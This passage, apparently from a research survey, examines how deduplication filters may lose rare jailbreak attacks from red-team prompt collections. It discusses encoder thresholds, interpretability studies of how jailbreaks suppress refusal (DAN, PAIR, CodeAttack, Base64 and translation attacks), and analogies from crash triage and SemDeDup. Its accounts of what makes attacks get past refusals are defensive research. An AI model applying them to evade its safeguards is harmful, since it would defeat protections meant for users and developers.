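A different encoder can change the result even more. Sha and colleagues tested seven encoders on their skill library at a fixed threshold of 0.9, and the share flagged as near-duplicates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. They inspected some of the closest pairs and found distinct skills on related topics. They concluded that the flagged shares reflected the encoders rather than the library, and reported only their lexical figures.

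Tran and colleagues found a smaller shift of the same kind. They scored the same outputs with three encoders, using a measure built from cosine similarities. The average was 3.8 points lower with MiniLM, a small encoder, and 5.3 points higher with E5-base than with BGE-large. Scores for individual examples had correlations above 0.9 between encoders, so the encoders ranked the outputs in much the same order but used different scales. When the researchers used E5-base for the program's own checks, the share of outputs that passed fell from 90 to 45 percent, although quality did not change on a separate measure. They attributed the drop to the thresholds.

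How many items merge at a given threshold also depends on the type of text. In *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text*, Kompaneets (2026) grouped the sentences in chapters of five English novels. Almost none merged at a threshold of 0.80 or above. Grouping reduced the number of separate items by 1.5 percent at 0.70 and by about 20 percent at 0.50. Kompaneets recommends 0.70 for ordinary prose. With the same encoder, and apparently the same threshold of 0.70, the reduction was 15 percent for scientific abstracts and 26 percent for European legal texts, which repeat more standard wording.

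Published thresholds are correspondingly varied. The first four rows below concern harmful requests, attack prompts or safety tests, and the others concern ordinary text.

| Work | Texts | Rule for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter | Harmful requests | Cosine of at least 0.9 |
| Narendra | Attack and harmless prompts | A shared run of 13 words, or a cosine of at least 0.85 |
| Hu and colleagues | Successful attack prompts | No threshold; closest pairs first, until 2,000 prompts remain |
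| Jin and colleagues | Chemistry and biology questions | Shared strings of characters |
| Tran and colleagues | Factual claims | Cosine of at least 0.92 |
| Kompaneets | Sentences from novels | Cosine of at least 0.70 |
| Sha and colleagues | Instructions for AI agents | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Tokpanov and colleagues | Web text | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4 or 0.8 |

A cosine threshold of 0.9 in one row may be looser than 0.85 in another if the encoders differ. Dataset makers who copy a threshold without checking it on the new collection don't know how strict the filter will be.

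Checking a random sample of matches helps, but it is a weak test for rare attacks. Suppose a filter matches all 1,000 pleas with one another and with the question about living characters. This produces 499,500 matches between pleas and 1,000 with the question. If only the matches with the question are wrong, 99.8 percent of all matches are correct, even though the filter may delete the only example of a different attack. A reviewer who checks 100 random matches has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no error.

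Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small model trained to judge whether two items are duplicates. For red-team prompts, such a model would need to train on pairs of prompts that have similar wording but work differently, and few such pairs exist for rare attacks.

### Negation, swapped roles and scope

An encoder that gives each text a single embedding is likely to place "Tell me who did not die in the last chapter" close to "Do not tell me who died in the last chapter", because the two prompts use almost the same words. But they differ in scope (the part of the sentence that "not" applies to), so the first is an attack on the library's rule and the second is a reader's request to avoid spoilers.

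*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on earlier geometric work by Kang and colleagues. For search, a text's embedding must be close to those of the things it mentions. The best single embedding for that purpose is roughly a sum of the embeddings of the text's parts. But a sum is the same in any order, so it tends to lose who did what to whom, which adjective belongs to which noun, and what a negation covers. Real encoders keep some of this information, because each token's numbers depend partly on the tokens around it.

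To see whether training could fix the problem, the researchers trained four encoders to match questions with relevant passages. They then trained a second version of each with added pairs of sentences that were worded almost the same but differed in meaning. The standard versions gave high similarity scores to sentence pairs that differed by a negation or a swapped role, and nearly the maximum score when only a spatial relation had changed. Training on the added pairs clearly lowered the scores for negations and spatial changes, but did not reliably separate sentences with swapped roles.

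The extra training also made the encoders worse at ordinary search. On a standard measure of how well they ranked relevant documents, three small encoders lost 8 to 9 percent and a larger one lost 40 percent. An encoder trained this way might therefore miss more true rewordings, although Ralev and colleagues tested search, not duplicate removal.

One proposal is to use embeddings only to find candidate pairs, then check each pair with a program that compares the two texts token by token. MaxSim, a common method that finds the best match for each token and adds up the scores, rated the altered sentences as nearly identical to the originals. A small neural network that learned from the whole table of token similarities was much better at telling them apart. It takes more computation per pair, but a filter would need to run it only on the candidates.

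The altered sentences were short and generated by a program. The experiment shows that an embedding filter can make this mistake, but not how often real attacks differ in these ways.

### Encoded, long and non-English prompts

The studies above did not test encoded attacks, which are requests written in a cipher or in a format such as Base64, but some of what a filter would do with them can be inferred. Base64 turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, normally without spaces. A lexical filter therefore counts the string as one word, and a prompt containing only that string has no five-word shingles to compare. An encoder would split the string into fragments that carry little of the message's meaning, so it might place two encoded prompts close together because both are encoded, even if the requests differ.

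Decoding the prompts first would let the filter compare their contents, but an encoded prompt would then become identical to its plain version. The filter could delete the encoded one, even though the encoding made the attack work.

Long prompts pose a more definite risk, because encoders have a maximum input length and often cut off the rest. By default, the widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 word pieces, and BGE-large uses only the first 512 tokens. If two prompts open with the same 600-word story and end in different requests, either encoder will give them the same embedding, so their similarity is exactly 1 and no threshold can separate them. Truncation may also have raised the high shares that Sha and colleagues found, if many of their skills were long and began with the same template.

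The usual remedy is to split a long text into chunks and compute an embedding for each. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with Olmo's training data, using chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. The maker must then decide how many chunks have to match before two prompts count as duplicates. If one were enough, prompts with the same opening would still match. The plain plea is shorter than the 50-token minimum, so calibration on this data may not apply to pairs of one-line prompts.

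There is little direct evidence on prompts in languages other than English. Sha and colleagues used an English-only library, and Tran and colleagues leave other languages to future work. Yang and colleagues filtered requests in eight languages using SimHash, which compares short fingerprints of the text, followed by a comparison of weighted word counts. Both methods depend on shared text, so they should usually fail to match a request with its translation. Word shingles are also harder to use with Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, so a program must first decide where each word ends.

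Multilingual encoders have the opposite weakness. They are designed to place translations close together, so a filter that uses one may match an English attack with its Welsh translation. That is useful when the language doesn't affect whether the attack works. But if a chatbot refuses the English prompt and answers the Welsh one, the filter could remove the only version that works.

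## Whether similar prompts are the same attack

Whether a filter loses an attack when it merges two prompts depends on what counts as the same attack. The prompts might share their wording, their harmful request, their method, or the flaw in the model that lets them work. Filters mostly compare wording, but a developer who wants a list of things to fix cares about flaws, which are much harder to observe.

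### Four kinds of sameness

Two prompts have the same wording if their text is identical or nearly identical by the filter's measure. They make the same harmful request if they ask for the same forbidden thing. In the library example, the plain plea and the crossword both ask for the ending of a novel but share no phrases. A plea for another borrower's address could use almost the same words as the plain plea and still be a different request.

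Prompts in the same attack family share a method, meaning that they get past the rule in the same way. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates method from request by constructing pairs of prompts. Some pairs have the same framing, such as a film script or a trusted adviser, but different harmful goals, while others have the same goal but different framings. A shared goal is weak evidence of a shared method. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, groups attacks by intent and warns that those with the same label can work quite differently.

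*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts the dialogues from a student exercise at Sapienza into seven method families. The largest, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51 percent of the dialogues, and a family that broad probably contains attacks that some other researcher would separate. The paper also includes a category for prompts that exposed a flaw without using any method, where students simply asked for something forbidden and received it.

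Two attacks share an underlying flaw if the same weakness in the model lets both work. Suppose the library's chatbot has learned to refuse questions about "the ending" but not questions about facts that give the ending away. Asking who is alive in the last chapter and asking who attends the funeral would both exploit that weakness. One test is to repair the weakness behind one attack and see whether the other still works. The repair has to be narrow, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss novels at all will resist both attacks even if they exploit different weaknesses.

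The four kinds of sameness come apart in the library's collection:

| Compared with the plain plea | Wording | Request | Method | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same plea with "sick" instead of "ill" | Nearly the same | Same | Same | Probably the same |
| The same plea, but for a borrower's address | Nearly the same | Different | Same | Probably the same |
| The question about living characters | Similar | Same | Different | Probably different |
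| The crossword | Different | Same | Different | Unknown |

### Templates, repeated requests and near misses

Many jailbreaks are templates, fixed texts with a gap for the harmful request. Prompts built from a long template share most of their text, so a filter is likely to treat them as duplicates. That seems reasonable for a list of flaws, since the prompts all use one method.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) offers a little support for treating such prompts as one attack. It compares two successful attacks that lead a model from a harmless topic, through a linking idea, to a harmful request. One ended in chemistry and the other in structural engineering. In both, the route by which internal features influenced the answer changed markedly, and new features became active. But the changes differed a good deal in size (12 new features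 in one case, 3 in the other), and two cases are too few to establish a rule.

A template also works better for some requests than for others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 300 times 35 is 10,500. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful method worked for only 14 percent of the requests. Keeping just one of its 300 prompts would hide which requests it worked for, and a prompt chosen at random would probably be one that failed.

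The opposite case is one request made by many methods. An embedding may reflect the request more than the method, so a filter could merge attacks that work differently. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector that gave similar scores to harmful requests in three very different wrappers: a persona with no rules, a fill-in-the-blank text and a role-play. The words of the harmful request contributed more to the score than the words of the wrapper. However, the detector used token embeddings from a very small model and was built to recognise harm. A general-purpose encoder may give the wrapper more weight, especially when the wrapper is much longer than the request.

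The hardest case is two nearly identical prompts of which only one succeeds. Small surface changes can decide the outcome. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested 100 slightly altered versions of each request against a safety filter, and between 1 and 41 versions per request got through.

When one version of a prompt works and similar versions fail, they may all target the same weakness, with most falling just short. This is a simpler explanation than a separate flaw that only the successful version exploits. If the plea about a sick aunt works and the one about an ill aunt fails, the chatbot probably doesn't have a special flaw concerning the word "sick". A single failure may also be due to chance. A developer should still keep the version that worked, because it is the better test of a repair.

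### The merging argument, premise by premise

The charge that filters merge different attacks can be set out as a short argument:

1. Filters compare the text of prompts.
2. Attacks with similar text can exploit different flaws.
3. Therefore, a filter can delete the only example of a flaw.

The first premise is true of nearly every filter in use. Exact and lexical filters work directly on the text, and an embedding summarizes the text and can miss a negation or a swapped role. The similarity measure that Timm and colleagues use is an exception because it compares the techniques in two attacks. But someone has to identify those techniques first, which is difficult when the attack is new.

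The second premise is plausible, and the question about living characters shows what such a case would look like. Finding one in a real model is harder. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases do not establish one, because they may all have exploited the same flaw with varying strength. Most research on model internals compares attacks that read very differently, such as a role-play and a piece of code, so it can show that dissimilar attacks exploit different flaws but not whether similar ones do. Pairs of attacks with matched wording and different methods would be the most useful evidence, but no one seems to have tested a large set of them.

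The conclusion follows only if the deleted prompt was the last surviving example of its flaw and the filter kept the other member of the pair. The loss is possible under those conditions, but the argument gives no estimate of how often it happens.

Losing rare attacks matters more when a model has many separate flaws. If most attacks exploit one flaw, merging a rare attack with a common one is harmless, because a developer who studies the common attack and repairs the flaw will stop both. But the developer may never learn of the flaw behind the rare attack if each family of attacks exploits a different one.

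### What happens inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers compare activations to see whether two attacks affect a model in the same way.

An early study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), suggested that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism. The researchers ran harmful requests with and without various jailbreaks through four open models and recorded the average difference in activations for each type of jailbreak. The differences clustered by type. The researchers then subtracted one type's average difference from a model's activations while it processed jailbreaks of that type and others. Depending on the model and the type, between 0 and 14 percent of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 57 to 71 percent when the researchers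 subtracted a random vector of the same length.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2024 identified a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, and that others have since found several independent ones. Models also represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, so some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

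Kirch and colleagues tested whether successful attacks have something in common. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. When the training data included every jailbreak method, the best probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

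The researchers then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving one out each time. Average accuracy on the omitted method ranged from 41 to 79 percent, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was usually below 70. It was highest for the Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, but allow that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

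The drop in accuracy may overstate the difference between methods. The researchers trained the original probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, but the test set for a method left out of training seems to have contained all 300 of its prompts. If a method works on 90 percent of requests and a probe predicts failure for most of them, the probe will score far below 50 percent, even if it ranks the successes above the failures. Accuracy therefore depends both on whether the signs of success are the same for the new method and on whether the new method succeeds about as often as the old ones. A ranking measure such as AUC would separate these two effects.

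Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to alter the models' activations during answers to 100 plain harmful requests. Without this change, the models complied with 21 percent of the requests on average. Compliance rose to 41 percent when the researchers pushed the activations towards what the best probes associated with success, and fell to about 5 percent when they pushed the other way. This is good evidence that the probes detect something that affects behaviour. It doesn't show that each family depends on a different feature, because the requests contained no jailbreak.

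The results from Ball and colleagues and from Kirch and colleagues can both be right. Attacks may work through different mechanisms that all end with the model failing to refuse. Subtracting a vector may restore refusal whichever mechanism an attack used, so the same vector might stop two attacks that work differently.

*HARC* (2026) compares three attacks: DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules; PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. While the model processed the prompt, DAN suppressed the signal for refusal but left the signal for harmfulness intact. PAIR did roughly the reverse. CodeAttack suppressed both, which made its prompts look much like harmless ones. Once the model began to answer, DAN and PAIR became hard to tell apart, and only CodeAttack remained distinct. A researcher would therefore count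 three mechanisms at the first stage but two at the second. At some layers of the model, the signals for harmfulness and refusal merged, so a researcher who looked only there could not have separated the attacks.

The number of distinct flaws may also vary between models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the 100 most likely first tokens of an answer with and without an attack, for nine ways of altering a prompt. In Gemma 4, 76 percent of the dangerous openings began with a token that was not among the 100 without the attack. In Qwen 3.8, the most common pattern, at 57 percent, was a token that was already among those 100 but became dangerous only in the context of the attack. Gemma 3 showed a mixture. The figures pool all nine alterations, and the researchers do not claim to have found the causes. But collections often stay in use after the model they were written for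 has been replaced, and if the same attacks work differently in different models, two prompts that are redundant for one model may expose separate flaws in its successor.

The way attacks carry over from one model to another is further evidence for common causes. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and more often when the models represent harmless text in similar ways. Persona attacks carry over more readily than ciphers. This suggests that many attacks exploit something models share rather than a quirk in one developer's safety training. Even so, two attacks could work on many models while exploiting different things those models have in common.

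Nobody has established how many flaws the known attack families exploit. Evidence from model internals suggests more than one, though probably fewer than the number of families. *TERM* (2026) also supports this with plots of activations from Llama-3.1-8B, in which jailbreak families are scattered over several regions and overlap with harmless prompts, but it presents the plots only as a qualitative picture.

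### Whether a detector misses a family it has not seen

If a safety classifier can recognise attack families that were missing from its training data, a deduplication filter that removes a whole family does little harm. This holds whatever happens inside the model under attack.

Two experiments give opposite answers. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) retrained a classifier repeatedly, each time leaving out one type of jailbreak and testing on it. The classifier was less likely to detect types with more distinct strategies. Part of the variation came from the amount of training data, because leaving out character role-play, the most common type, left the fewest examples to learn from.

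*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a similar test, in which its detector caught 99.98 percent of attacks from families it had never seen, with no false alarms. The attacks in all four families were meant to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The detector could have done well by learning to recognise this shared goal, or some trace that automated attacks leave in the text, so the result may not extend to families with different goals.

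The two experiments also divide attacks differently, one by strategy and the other by the tool or paper they came from. Together, they suggest that losing a family of attacks does the most damage when its method is unlike the others and its goal is rare in the collection. Neither tested rare variants that closely resemble a common attack, which a detector might catch because of that resemblance.

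### An analogy from software testing

Software testers have had the same problem for longer, and they can check their filters against known answers. The comparison below is an analogy, not evidence about language models.

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that crash it. Many of the crashing inputs trigger the same bug, so testers remove duplicates. One common method uses the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The tester turns the last few entries into a short code, called a stack hash, and treats crashes with the same code as duplicates.

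Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked this method on cxxfilt, a small programming tool with years of later bug fixes on record. A cruder method, based on which parts of the code had run, had counted 57,142 crashing inputs as unique. They ran every input on 812 versions of the program and noted which change stopped each crash. Splitting one large update into its separate fixes brought the total to nine fixes, and they counted all the inputs that stopped crashing the program after the same fix as one bug.

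Stack hashing reduced the crashes to 595 hashes for the nine bugs, so many duplicates remained. It also merged crashes that had different causes. About 16 percent of the hashes, or roughly 95, matched crashes from more than one bug. These are called shared hashes in the table below.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Shared hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
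| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bug G fits the merging argument. It caused only two crashes, and each shared its hash with a crash from another bug. A tester who kept one crash per hash would have lost bug G unless one of those two crashes happened to be kept. Klees and colleagues also found five cases, apparently within individual fuzzer runs, in which a bug's only crash had a shared hash.

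Whether a bug merged with others depended on where the program crashed. Bug I produced only 10 crashes but had four hashes to itself, while bug F produced 232 crashes and shared 14 of its 15 hashes. Rarity still mattered, because a bug with fewer crashes had fewer chances to get a hash of its own.

In *FirmReBugger*, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) explain how two different bugs can look identical. They studied firmware, the software built into devices such as smart locks. In one program, two nearby areas of memory could each overflow because of a separate coding mistake. Either overflow could overwrite the same stored address, and the program crashed later when it tried to use that address. A filter that compared crash locations would have treated the two bugs as one, and a developer who fixed the first would have left the second in place.

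Duong and colleagues don't report how often such merges occur. To avoid them, they write an exact condition for each known bug, replay every input, and record which conditions it meets. They wrote 313 conditions for 61 programs. This method is much more reliable than comparing crashes, but it can only identify bugs that someone has already described.

### Grouping crashes by embedding

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) replaced stack hashes with embeddings, so its method is closer to the filters that people use on prompts. For each crash, the program computes separate embeddings of the call stack, a shortened version of it, and a report from a tool that detects memory errors. It scales the three embeddings to the same length, adds them together, and clusters the results with a variant of HDBSCAN, the clustering program that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran on contest prompts.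 A cluster can have as few as two crashes, and a crash that fits no cluster becomes its own group.

The researchers tested GPTrace on more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. Their main measure of wrongful merging was purity. If *C*ⱼ is the set of crashes in group *j*, *L*ᵢ is the set of crashes that bug *i* caused, and *N* is the total number of crashes, then:

Purity = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ |*C*ⱼ ∩ *L*ᵢ|

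Purity is the share of all crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group. GPTrace's purity averaged 98 percent. Its inverse purity, which falls when a bug's crashes are spread over several groups, averaged 94 percent.

Purity drops very little when rare bugs are lost, because it is based on the number of crashes and a rare bug causes few. The program xmllint had eight known bugs, but two other encoders that the researchers tried each put all of xmllint's crashes in a single group. A developer who examined one crash from that group would have missed seven of the eight bugs, yet purity was still 79 percent, because one bug had caused about that share of the crashes. One of those encoders averaged 97 percent purity across all 14 programs, only a point below the encoder the researchers preferred.

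Herter and colleagues also report how many other bugs have crashes in the same group as each bug, a measure that gives every bug equal weight. The average was 0.7 for GPTrace, which uses embeddings, and 0.5 for Crashwalk, which uses stack hashes. GPTrace therefore merged different bugs slightly more, but it saved testers a great deal of work by creating 0.8 unnecessary groups per bug, compared with 24.9 for Crashwalk.

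When several clusterings score about equally well, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups. The researchers accept that this merges some bugs because an overlooked bug will probably turn up again after developers fix the others and rerun the fuzzer. That reasoning applies to a company that tests its model continually, but it is much weaker for a collection from a single contest, because the person who thought of the crossword may never enter another.

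### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference is that a software bug can be identified by its fix. Klees and colleagues could say two crashes had the same cause because one small change to the code stopped both. A flaw in a language model usually has no such fix. Developers retrain the model or add a separate filter, and either can change the model's responses to thousands of unrelated prompts. If retraining the library's chatbot on pleas also stops the crossword attack, the two attacks may have shared a flaw, or the chatbot may have become more cautious overall.

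Under a naive version of the fuzzing rule, a vector from Ball and colleagues that stops a dozen types of jailbreak would prove that they all exploit a single flaw. That inference can be misleading because a broad fix may address several flaws. Klees and colleagues guarded against this mistake by reading each code change and separating any that fixed several bugs. Researchers can't yet divide a vector this way because it has no lines of code to read.

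Stack hashes and GPTrace compare records of what happened inside the program when it failed, whereas a prompt filter usually compares only the inputs. GPTrace's 98 percent is therefore not an estimate of how well embeddings would sort red-team prompts. A closer equivalent of GPTrace would group attacks by the model's activations or answers. But only people with access to the model's internals can record its activations, and the results from *HARC* suggest that the groups would depend on the layer and the moment at which the activations were recorded.

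Language models are also less predictable than most programs. An input that triggers a bug in cxxfilt generally does so every time, while a jailbreak may work once in a hundred attempts. A model's weakness can also be partly repaired. Two attacks may therefore share a flaw to some degree, which a count of distinct bugs can't show.

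## Which prompt survives from a group of matches

The charge that filters keep typical prompts and drop unusual ones is true of some rules for choosing the representative and false of others.

Suppose the library's filter puts 60 prompts into one group. Fifty-seven are ordinary pleas, and three are close, rare variants that begin as pleas but ask which characters are alive in the last chapter. The filter will keep one of the 60.

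### Five rules applied to one group

A filter that chooses at random, as Golchin and Wetter's did, keeps one of the three variants 5 percent of the time. Under other rules, the chance depends on the embeddings, the order of prompts in the file or a score. Two of these rules use the centroid, which is the average of a set of embeddings.

| Prompt the filter keeps | Chance that it is one of the three variants |
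|---|---|
| Nearest the centroid | Close to zero if the variants lie at the edge of the group |
| Farthest from the centroid | Close to certain if the variants lie farther out than every plea |
| Random | 5% |
| First seen | 5% if the file is in random order |
| Highest quality score | Anything from zero to certain, depending on the score |

The centroid rules give opposite results because the pleas outnumber the variants 19 to 1, which pulls the centroid toward the pleas. If the 57 pleas all had the same embedding and the variants all lay 30 degrees away from it, at a cosine similarity of 0.87, the centroid would be 1.4 degrees from the pleas and 28.6 degrees from the variants. The nearest prompt would always be a plea and the farthest would always be a variant. Real pleas differ from one another, however, and one with many spelling mistakes might lie farther out than any variant. A filter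 that keeps only the farthest prompt would then keep that plea.

Keeping the first prompt in each group amounts to a random choice only if the file is in random order. Collections are often in order of submission, and people tend to modify attacks that have already worked. A rare variant is therefore likely to come after the attack it was based on, and if the two are similar enough to match, the filter will delete the variant.

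A quality score makes sense when the matches are copies that differ in quality. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a filter for training videos that keeps the copy with the highest resolution. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of resolution. If the score measures fluency, the filter will keep a polished prompt over a misspelled one, even if the misspelling is the reason the attack works. If it measures past success, the filter will keep whichever prompt worked best on the particular model used for testing.

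A maker can also keep more than one prompt from each group. Keeping five of the 60 at random raises the chance of including at least one variant to 23 percent, and keeping ten raises it to 43 percent.

### How SemDeDup chooses

The charge is false of the standard rule in SemDeDup, a widely used embedding filter. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, developed it to shrink the huge collections of images and web text that developers use for training. It has four steps:

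1. An encoder computes an embedding for each item.
2. K-means sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each item to the nearest centroid, recalculates the centroids, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, the filter computes the cosine similarity of every pair and matches the pairs above a threshold.
4. From each group of matches, it keeps the item farthest from the cluster's centroid and deletes the others.

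The clusters make the search practical. Dividing LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned images, into 50,000 clusters reduces the number of comparisons from about 190,000 trillion to about 5 trillion.

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trace the rule in the last step to an earlier hypothesis about the value of hard examples for training. A current version of the filter from NVIDIA lets users choose which item to keep. NVIDIA's guide, *Semantic Deduplication*, lists the options as "hard" (the default), "easy" and "random". The guide does not define these words, but they presumably mean the farthest item, the nearest item and a random one. If so, a user who chose "easy" would get exactly the filter that the charge describes.

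Abbas and colleagues compared the three rules by using each to cut LAION-440M to 40 percent of its size and training an image model on the result. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. Accuracy was 66.90 percent with either the farthest images or random ones, and 66.73 percent with the nearest, a difference they call negligible. The choice of rule seems to matter little for a developer who wants good average accuracy. But the test could easily miss the loss of rare items, because a few unusual images have almost no effect on an average over many common categories.

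The published code differs slightly from the four-step description. It deletes a prompt if any match lies farther from the centroid, even if it deletes that match too. Suppose prompt B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. If A is farthest from the centroid and C is nearest, the code deletes B because it matches A, then deletes C because it matches B. A greedy keep-first filter using the same order would keep C.

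The code sometimes keeps more than one item from a group of linked matches, which can save a rare variant. Suppose the misspelled plea lies farther out than the three variants but on the opposite side of the group, so it does not match them. The code keeps both the misspelled plea and one of the variants, because no match of that variant lies farther out.

### When the farthest prompt is the wrong one

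SemDeDup measures distance from the centroid of the whole k-means cluster, which may contain much more than one group of matches. The clusters in LAION-440M held 8,748 images on average. A prompt that is unusual within its group of matches may therefore still be close to the centroid. Suppose a cluster contains the group of 60 along with thousands of other prompts about fictional characters. The centroid will be near those other prompts. The three variants also mention characters, so they may be closer to the centroid than the pleas are, in which case the filter would delete all three and keep a plea.

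The rule can also keep an unusual item and delete all the typical ones. Abbas and colleagues show sample pages from one cluster of web text before and after filtering. The first sample contains many copies of a placeholder page that differ only in a person's name, along with a notice about connecting an account. The sample taken after removing 10 percent of the collection contains only the account notice. If nothing else remained in the cluster, the filter had deleted every copy of the placeholder page. The equivalent for the library would be to keep the question about living characters and lose the plain plea, which is also a distinct attack. Keeping both the nearest and the farthest member of each group would reduce this risk but leave one extra prompt per group.

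Which prompt survives also depends partly on chance. When Abbas and colleagues halved LAION-440M using different numbers of clusters, any two versions shared only about 90 percent of their images. The filter also misses matches that fall in separate clusters, and with 50,000 clusters it found an estimated 91 percent of the matches at that threshold. A rare variant may survive only because k-means put a similar prompt in another cluster.

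### Whether minority groups lose their share

Slyman and colleagues measured how SemDeDup changes the make-up of a collection, though they used pictures of people rather than prompts. They took 49,551 pictures from FACET, which has labels for apparent gender, skin tone and age, and filtered them ten times with different random starting points for k-means. They counted everyone outside the largest category as a minority, so their gender minority, for example, is everyone not labelled masculine.

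| Minority by | Share before | Points lost with SemDeDup | Points lost with FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 32.9% | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Skin tone | 51.3% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Age | 44.7% | 1.12 | 0.68 |

SemDeDup reduced the share of all three minorities by about one percentage point, even though it keeps the pictures farthest from the centroid. This is probably because lighting or background can put a picture far from the centroid, regardless of who is in it.

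These groups are far too large to represent a rare attack family. The "minority" by skin tone is more than half of the collection. The average shift could be small even if a rare family were lost entirely, because removing a family of three prompts from a collection of 10,000 would change the shares by only 0.03 percentage points.

The filter in the last column, FairDeDup, is the researchers' modification of SemDeDup. Its user first lists the groups that the collection should represent. In each cluster, the filter tracks how closely, on average, the pictures it has kept resemble each listed group. From each new set of matches, it keeps the picture that most resembles the group with the lowest average. For their main experiment, Slyman and colleagues listed 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. FairDeDup recovered between about two fifths and three quarters of the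 share that each minority had lost. The maker of a red-team collection could list attack families in the same way, but the list would leave out any family that nobody had noticed yet.

The main experiment tested whether filtering makes a trained model less fair. The researchers trained image models on LAION-400M, a similar collection of web images, and on versions that SemDeDup and FairDeDup had cut in half. They asked each model to recognise people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, and compared how often it recognised members of different groups. The table shows, in percentage points, the average gap between two groups across the roles, then the largest gap for any one role.

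| Groups | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and narrowed all four age gaps. For skin tone, the average gap grew while the largest one shrank. The researchers appear to have trained one model on each version of the data, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test of image search, SemDeDup again made gender bias worse on every measure and had mixed effects for race and age.

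Standard accuracy hardly changed with either filter. On ImageNet, the share of images for which the right answer was among the model's top five fell from 89.9 to 89.7 percent. A developer who checked only that figure would have missed the wider gender gaps, which is a good reason to be cautious about the finding that the choice of representative makes no difference.

### Evidence from text

Abbas and colleagues also applied SemDeDup to C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained small language models on what remained. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on the full data scored 47.1 on their main set of test texts. Keeping 80 percent of the pages gave 49.0 with SemDeDup and 50.7 with random deletion. Keeping 20 percent gave 70.2 with SemDeDup and 95.1 with random deletion.

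SemDeDup did better than random deletion on all 11 sources of test text, which included patents, film subtitles and mathematics problems. This is some evidence that the filter does not remove whole genres of text. But a genre is much larger than a rare attack family, and random deletion is a low standard. The comparison also used embeddings from a general-purpose language model, a type that NVIDIA now advises against for this purpose, so the filter may delete different pages with a newer encoder.

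*CuraWeb* (2026), a more recent paper about a collection of web pages, found that strict filtering can remove specialised material. The collection's makers worried that a fixed cosine threshold, such as 0.95, deletes too many documents near the boundary, so they replaced it with weighted voting for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. They report that this preserved many more technical documents. But a milder filter keeps more of almost everything, so this result would be evidence of a bias against unusual text only if the fixed threshold had deleted a larger share of technical documents than of ordinary pages.

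### How k-means absorbs small groups

Some filters skip the search for matches and keep one prompt from each k-means cluster. This is much riskier for a rare attack, because k-means may not put it in its own cluster.

K-means tries to minimise the squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between each item and the centroid of its cluster:

E = Σⱼ Σₓ∈*C*ⱼ (*x* − *m*ⱼ)²

Here *C*ⱼ is a cluster and *m*ⱼ is its centroid. Suppose a collection has 990 common prompts spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and 10 prompts from a rare family at 2.5. The gap between the two groups is 1.5 times the width of the common group, so a person looking at a plot would immediately see two clusters.

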